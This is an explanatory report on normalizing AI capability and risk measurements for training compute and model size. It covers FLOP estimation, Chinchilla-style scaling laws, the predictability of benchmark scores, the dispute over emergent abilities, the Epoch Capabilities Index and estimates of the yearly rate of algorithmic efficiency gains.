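# Normalizing AI Capability and Risk Measurements for Compute and Model Size

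## What does it mean to judge a model relative to its compute and size?

Normalizing a measurement of an AI model means comparing the model's test result with the result expected given its training resources. These resources are usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and model size, the number of adjustable numbers it contains. A raw test score measures how capable a model is, while a normalized score measures how capable it is relative to those resources. An enormous model may be very capable and still perform only as well as expected for its compute and size. A small model may be too weak to hurt anyone but score far above what is expected, which is evidence that its developer has found a much better way of training. Both facts matter when assessing AI risk, but they call for different responses.

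### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a structure called an architecture. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which the developer exposes the model to data and the parameters change in response. The data for a language model is mostly text, which developers cut into tokens (words or fragments of words).

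Every change to the parameters takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a chip can perform each second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its top speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

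Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

**C ≈ 6ND**

Training a model takes approximately C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of six. In the forward pass, the model processes a token to produce its prediction, and each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so it adds four operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

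Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand A100 chips running at top speed would need a little over three weeks. Real training runs are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a large public database of AI models, puts typical use at 30 to 50 percent of top speed, so the run would take between six and eleven weeks.

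The formula is a decent approximation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a fuller count for Meta's Llama 2 models and got totals 12 percent higher for the smallest and 20 percent higher for the largest. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only part of the network, N should include only the parameters active for a given token.

A far bigger problem is that leading developers rarely publish N or D. Outsiders then have to estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed the chips probably reached. If outsiders don't know those figures either, they guess. Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones, such as its estimate for GPT-4, within a factor of about 31. These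 errors can all run in the same direction. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind the company's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Overestimating compute makes an unusually efficient model look ordinary.

### Size and compute are different yardsticks

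Larger models often take more compute to train, but a small model can also take a lot if the developer trains it on a huge amount of text. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on its AI law, describes several unnamed real models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second model is less than a sixth of the size of the first but took about 1.7 times the compute.

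Suppose both models got the same score on some test. The 600-million-parameter model would be impressive for its size but disappointing for its compute. Both judgments are valid. Size largely determines what hardware a model can run on and how much each answer costs, so it affects who can use the model once it exists. Compute matters for who could build another, because it is closer to the cost of making the model.

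### The stages at which a model uses compute

Developers build a modern model in stages, and C = 6ND in its simplest use covers only the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes these stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on massive amounts of varied data, and a language model learns to predict the next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines the base model with methods that include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well.

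Ignoring post-training compute was reasonable in 2024 but is harder to justify now. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in pre-training, and leading developers then turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning.

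Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divides this compute into three parts: the model generates an attempt (one forward pass), a reference model evaluates the same text (another forward pass), and the algorithm updates the parameters (the usual six operations per parameter). If the two models are the same size, the total is about ten operations per parameter for every token of every attempt. None of those tokens appear in the pre-training dataset, so an estimate based on the dataset alone is too low.

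Inference is the use of the model after training. It requires only a forward pass, so each token takes about 2N operations. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, a 500-token answer takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP. "Reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a chain of 20,000 tokens would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, forty times as much. The longer attempt will often score higher on a hard problem, even though the model and its training compute are the same. Two models' scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many tokens each generated.

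Some computation falls outside all of these stages. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most of this spending goes to experiments and other work around the final run. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research that yields only lessons for the researchers. Developers may also leave out the compute used to train a "teacher" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model with a low FLOP count can therefore have been expensive to develop.

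### Two ways of tracking capability

The comparison also needs a score, which comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to many models and mark in the same way. Benchmarks make models comparable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use. Some models have also trained on the test questions. Normalizing a score does not correct these problems, so they affect both of the approaches below.

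Absolute tracking means judging a model by what it can do, regardless of what it took to train. Compute-relative tracking compares the model's capability with the capability expected for its training compute. The expected values come from a reference trend, which is a fitted line of capability against compute. The difference between a model's measured score and that line is its residual.

Four invented models show how the approaches differ. Suppose that a capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, has an expected value of 40 at 10²⁴ FLOP and rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that models become dangerous at 75. Absolute tracking flags any model that scores 75 or higher, while compute-relative tracking flags any model that scores more than 10 points above the score expected for its compute.

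| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected score | Actual score | Absolute tracking | Compute-relative tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (weak, on trend) | 10²⁴ | 40 | 41 | No flag | No flag |
| Birch (strong, on trend) | 10²⁶ | 80 | 79 | Flag | No flag |
| Cedar (weak, above trend) | 10²⁴ | 40 | 60 | No flag | Flag |
| Oak (strong, above trend) | 10²⁵ | 60 | 80 | Flag | Flag |

Ash and Oak are easy to judge because the two assessors agree. Birch is dangerous by assumption, but an assessor who looked only at departures from the trend would approve it because it performs as expected. That would be a serious mistake, since being predictable doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

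Cedar scores 60 points, well short of the danger line, so the absolute assessor has nothing to report. But on the trend, a score of 60 should take 10²⁵ FLOP, and Cedar's developer used a tenth of that. If the same method works equally well in a larger run, using 10²⁵ FLOP would produce a model that scores 80, which is Oak. The compute-relative assessor can therefore warn of a dangerous model before it exists, while the absolute assessor detects the danger only when Oak arrives. The warning depends on the method working equally well at the larger scale, and Cedar's 20 extra points might not come from a better method at all, but from something like a leaked test.

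### Three jobs for a measure

Much disagreement about these measures comes from people wanting them for different purposes. These include deciding whether a particular model is dangerous now, warning that training methods have improved, and deciding which developers a rule covers.

Absolute capability is the natural measure for deciding whether a model is dangerous now. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to care how much compute was used to train the model. Training compute is a poor substitute because its link to risk is indirect. Heim and Koessler point out that compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that none of these correlations is tight. Capability is a much closer proxy for risk, but still only a proxy, because harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well potential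 victims can defend themselves.

One use of compute-relative tracking is to warn that methods have improved, and the warning matters well beyond the model that triggers it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. Under the "access effect", developers with less money can reach a given level of performance. Under the "performance effect", developers who keep spending the same amount get a better model. If Cedar's method spread, it would have both effects.

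In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, meaning their error at predicting text they had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. But the curve plots loss against release date, and either better methods or much larger training runs would make the loss fall faster. Telling them apart requires knowing how much compute each model took.

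Plain training compute is a crude guide to danger, but it works well for deciding whom a rule covers. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Test scores are available only once there is a model to test, and a developer could evade a rule by making its model underperform. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to determine what safeguards those models need. European law has such a filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models. Of the four invented models, only Birch exceeds that figure, although Oak is slightly more capable.

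A measure can be the best available for one of these purposes and a bad choice for another. Two chief scientists recently discussed pre-training loss, which is an example. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure across developers that could inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities.

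## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

Judging whether an AI model exceeds expectations requires a prediction of its performance. Researchers get this prediction from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. These formulas very accurately predict a model's error at guessing the next token, but are much less accurate for its score on any particular test. Assessors learn about danger from the test scores rather than the next-token error.

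### A formula for prediction error

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports results for models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so multiplying parameters, data or compute by a fixed factor cut the loss by the same proportion each time, as long as nothing else limited the model. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent, and using ten times as much compute, allocated efficiently,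 cut it by about 11 percent. Architectural details such as depth and width had little effect.

The paper also wrongly advised developers to use most of any extra compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers then trained models of 175 to 530 billion parameters, all on roughly 300 billion tokens.

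Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned Kaplan and colleagues' finding. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. One cause of the disagreement was that Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how quickly the parameters change during training) for short and long runs, which made training on less text look less effective than it could be. To test their result, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

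Their formula, often called the Chinchilla law, predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. It is above zero because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Doubling N shrinks the second term by about a fifth and does not change the other two, so a developer who only makes the model larger gets a smaller improvement from each doubling.

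Researchers find the five constants by searching for the values that best match the observed losses. Hoffmann's team ran the search from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result, but the search had a bug. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Their constants were quite different:

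| Constant | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original program averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the search stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the text penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The original fit had shown signs of a problem. It implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20, and error margins as narrow as the ones it reported would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and the original paper's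 two other methods.

The basic approach has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results are robust to three ways of counting parameters, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the fitting method as still widely used. But the correction matters for measuring departures from a trend. Chinchilla is larger than any model in the fit, so its expected loss is an extrapolation. That loss is 1.92 with the original constants and 1.97 with the corrected ones. For Gopher, the corrected constants give 2.00. Fixing the bug therefore changes Chinchilla's expected loss by about twice the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, two models that differ by seven points on MMLU.

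Total compute also doesn't quite determine expected loss, because the formula needs model size (N) and training tokens (D) separately. According to the corrected constants, a developer could have matched Gopher's loss with about half its compute by dividing that compute well between size and text. Many small models have the opposite imbalance from Gopher, with more text than is compute-optimal for their size. The 600-million-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines had 60,000 training tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the compute-optimal ratio, so its loss will be high for its compute.

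### Test scores follow an S-curve, at best

A test score has a floor, which is the score for guessing, and a ceiling of 100 percent. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it usually traces something like an S: flat, then steep, then flat again. The standard formula for this shape is

**score = σ(w · log C + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)**

Here C is training compute, and w and b are constants fitted for each test. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the expression in brackets. Four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, might then score 2, 12, 50 and 88 percent. The expression rises by the same amount at each step, but the score rises by 10 points, then 38, then 38 again. With only the weakest model's score, it would be very hard to predict when scores would start to rise steeply.

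In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen used public models from different developers to test how well such curves can forecast performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), sum up the answer as moderately well, and add that forecasting is hardest before models reach the steep part of the curve. A forecast of a dangerous skill would be most useful at that stage, before the skill takes off.

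### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some researchers think the steep part can be a real jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. GPT-3 models did very badly at three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and at four- and five-digit sums until it reached 3.1 × 10²³. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a major change of architecture.

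Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer that counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability of roughly p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent, which looks like a sudden jump, while the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, which looks like steady improvement.

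"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability as models grow come from how the models are tested. The jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared when answers were marked by how far they were from the correct one. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under two all-or-nothing marking schemes.

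This explains a lot, but it doesn't make the jumps predictable. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss on six of the emergent tasks improved smoothly while the scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that the smooth curve didn't show at what scale the scores would rise sharply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some jumps and leave others. All-or-nothing scoring also often suits risk assessment, because a program for breaking into a computer probably won't run if it is only 95 percent correct.

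A later paper by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), found a further obstacle to prediction, which is that the way multiple-choice answers are scored can weaken the link between training compute and results. It measured how closely the result on each question tracked compute, across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Rescaling the probability to count only the listed answers cut that share to 40 percent, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered it further.

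Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probability the model assigns to every wrong option as well as the correct one. A larger model might raise the probability of the correct option from 2 to 4 percent and still fail because the probability of a wrong option rose from 1 to 5 percent. The Brier score, a smoother measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not solve this problem.

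### How often the forecasts fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, to check whether scores on each task improved along a simple curve as loss fell. Scores on only 18 tasks (39 percent) did. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

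The remaining trends were fragile too. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on some common text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of common text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one training dataset looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and another looked better when they used computer code. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. One of them, CommonsenseQA, gave a clean trend in one group's results and an erratic one in the other's, possibly because of details like the number of answer options.

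The 39 percent comes from a single study's models, so it isn't a general success rate, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may well improve predictions. Other researchers report better results. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training FLOP. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), S-curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.56 percent, and a neural network trained to make the forecasts reduced the error to 1.99 percent.

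These results conflict less than they appear to, because forecasts seem to work when a researcher controls the training and to fail when models trained on different data are pooled. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, also finds a mixed record on individual tasks, but cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability when the training data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. Averaging across tasks also helps. The earlier study that Lourie and colleagues re-examined found that single tasks were hard to predict, but that an average over dozens of them gave a much clearer trend.

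### Putting models and tests on one scale

If averages are more predictable than single tests, a good average is worth looking for. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard benchmark scores for 77 publicly available base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama 2. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying quantities that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. One quantity, which they interpret as general capability, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and three together explained about 97 percent.

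Within a model family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The lines differed between families because some developers got more capability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could therefore restate any model's capability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more than 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and used them to predict the scores of 30 others. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, the predictions were accurate and far better than predictions from compute alone. The paper also published forecasts for future models, which held up on 20 later releases, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. So at least some jumps that had been considered unpredictable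 can be predicted from a model's other scores. For compute-relative tracking, the results suggest that compute is a good guide within a model family but a poor one across families, and outside assessors usually have to compare models across families.

Ho and colleagues used a similar idea to build a capability index. Old benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and new ones start out too hard, so few models from different years have taken the same tests. They assumed that every model has a capability, every benchmark has a difficulty, and that

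**score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope, which is how fast scores rise with capability, is steep if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of shared tests connects them. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

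The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method. Epoch AI now calculates it from 41 benchmarks, using a Bayesian version of the model that also produces margins of error. The public index has different units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 on its medium setting at 150.

Nothing in the calculation uses training compute, so any relationship with compute is a finding and not an assumption. Ho and colleagues looked for one within three families whose members share a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. They fitted

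**capability = k · ln(FLOP) + b**

and got an average k of 0.168. The logarithm is the natural one, so 0.168 is the gain from multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. A tenfold increase adds 0.168 × 2.303, or about 0.39 units. This is roughly the distance from the original GPT-4 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The constant b measures the quality of the recipe, and the yearly rate at which recipes improve comes from tracking how b rises over time.

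The slope, k, is uncertain because it was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and it varies between generations: 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so low. They also fitted a line through every model with a compute estimate, which gave 0.22, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so this slope includes some of the effect of better recipes.

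### How firm is an "expected" score?

The uncertainty in k matters a lot when translating a surprising score into compute. Suppose a model is 0.3 units above its expected capability. That gap corresponds to 4.5 times as much compute with Llama 2's slope, and 12 times as much with Llama 3.1's. An assessor could report with some confidence that the model was unusually efficient, but not by how much.

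Errors in the compute figure add to this. At the average slope, an error of a factor of 3, the margin on Epoch AI's "confident" estimates, moves the expected capability by 0.18 units. Residuals based on its "speculative" estimates are close to useless because the margin there is a factor of 31. An error that large moves the expected capability by 0.58 units, more than the distance between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1-mini.

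The kind of line the assessor fits also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift test scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute, and fits a line through the best performance attainable at each level of compute instead of the average. A model that beats this upper limit deserves a closer look, because very few should do so if the limit is well fitted, whereas roughly half of all models will beat an average.

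Developers can predict capability from compute most reliably for their own models, because they know the compute, data and training recipe, and can train a series of small models to establish the trend before training a large one. Loss is the most predictable measure in this setting, followed by an average over many benchmarks. Outsiders can make similar but less precise predictions for families of open models whose size and training data are public. For a closed model with an unknown recipe, only a very large departure from the trend would stand out from the noise.

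An average is also a poor guide to any one skill, since a model could be on trend overall and well above it at hacking. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability implied on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has separate scores for areas such as mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity for this reason.

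## How fast does efficiency ordinarily improve?

Expected scores go out of date because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better methods add about 0.3 units a year on its capability scale, even if training compute stays fixed. A model that scores 0.3 units above a line fitted to last year's models therefore shows only a normal year's improvement. Assessors need to know the normal gain before they can call a gain surprising, but estimates of the normal efficiency gain range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of that disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

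### Estimating the rate from past models

Researchers usually state the rate as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year. At 3 times a year, a score that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 3 × 10²⁴ next year and 10²⁴ the year after. To estimate the rate, they model capability as a function of compute and release date, and attribute to better methods any improvement that the extra compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting inputs.

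The best-known estimate is historical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections of text. They took the Chinchilla law and let a model's parameters and training tokens count for more the later it came out:

**N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))**

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are fitted yearly growth rates. Compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The fitted sum is about 0.99, so the compute needed for a given loss fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, or halved every 8.4 months.

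The first version of the paper gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues published a conference version later that year with updated data, which gives an estimate of about 8 months and an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, equivalent to 1.5 to 64 times a year. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure of roughly 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

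Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, but nothing in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, as the paper points out. The fit also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit cannot easily separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

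The Rosetta Stone paper gets around part of this problem because it takes k, the effect of compute, from families of models that share a recipe, and only then tracks b, the quality of the recipe. Among the most capable models at each date, Ho and colleagues found that b rose by 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the yearly fall in compute is

**e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6**

The estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on k. Llama 2's slope gives a factor of 4 per year and Llama 3.1's gives a factor of 20, and the confidence intervals for the three Llama families run from 1 to 50. For the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient but not necessarily the most capable, the paper's central estimate is a factor of about 9 per year, with a range of 3 to 40.

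### Catching up is faster than pushing ahead

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to two different rates. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability achievable with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Catch-up progress can be faster because later developers know the capability is achievable, may learn how the first developer reached it, and can train on the outputs of existing models.

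Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured the second rate for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks, listed each model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The slope of the line is the rate for that score. This method needs no equation linking capability to compute. Scher repeated it for scores from 5 to 60. A weighted average of the slopes is about 60× per year, and the median is 16×.

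A critic replied that the individual results varied too much to trust. The compute needed to reach one score fell by a factor of 2 a year, and for another score by a factor of 30,000. The critic first blamed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models that many people think used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods. Scher reran the analysis without them and got estimates of 44 and 16 times a year, and the critic withdrew that claim. Other objections stand. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on leaked questions. Many also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores by using inference compute that the method doesn't count. Scher thinks this last point matters little for catastrophic risk, because running a model on a harmful task usually costs little compared with what a serious attacker can spend.

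Scher and the critic disagreed less than it seemed. The critic agreed that 3-fold a year is too low for catch-up, and Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year rather than 60-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. When both forecast how much the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall in a year, Scher expected 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold.

This kind of line can be badly wrong when it is based on only a few models. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gives an extreme example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year, but it is far more likely that Grok 4 was inefficient.

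*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides much better evidence for the difference between frontier and catch-up progress. It uses compute, release period and developer to explain the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, and attributes the remaining differences to the individual models. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

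Compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models, and the best model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best one at the start. Methods mattered far more for models with lower scores. The compute needed to score 15 percent (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers.

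They also found that efficiency varies widely even between models from the same developer. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. If that spread is symmetrical on a log scale, about one model in ten will exceed its developer's usual efficiency by a factor of 6 or more, even if the yearly rate of improvement stays the same. A single efficient model is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up.

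### Some gains grow with scale

A single yearly rate holds only if a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training new models with old methods. The biggest change they examined was from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once and underlie today's language models.

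In small runs, the team swapped components such as the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters) one at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced it by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the move from LSTMs, predicts a total gain of 21.7 times, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Even including other researchers' estimates for changes the team did not test, the total gain was under 100 times, far below 22,000.

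Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

Some algebra shows why. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵖ with the old method and C⁻ᑫ with the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match the new method at C. Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the improvement:

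**gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)**

If p and q are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is 20 percent larger than p, the gain doubles with every 32-fold increase in compute and grows tenfold with every 100,000-fold increase. A method that saves a factor of 5 at 10¹⁸ FLOP would save a factor of 50 at 10²³.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and found a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction (using smaller models and more text) 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain, and the two largest changes together account for 88 percent. The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023.

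The exact figures are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more robust, since it held when the team varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction.

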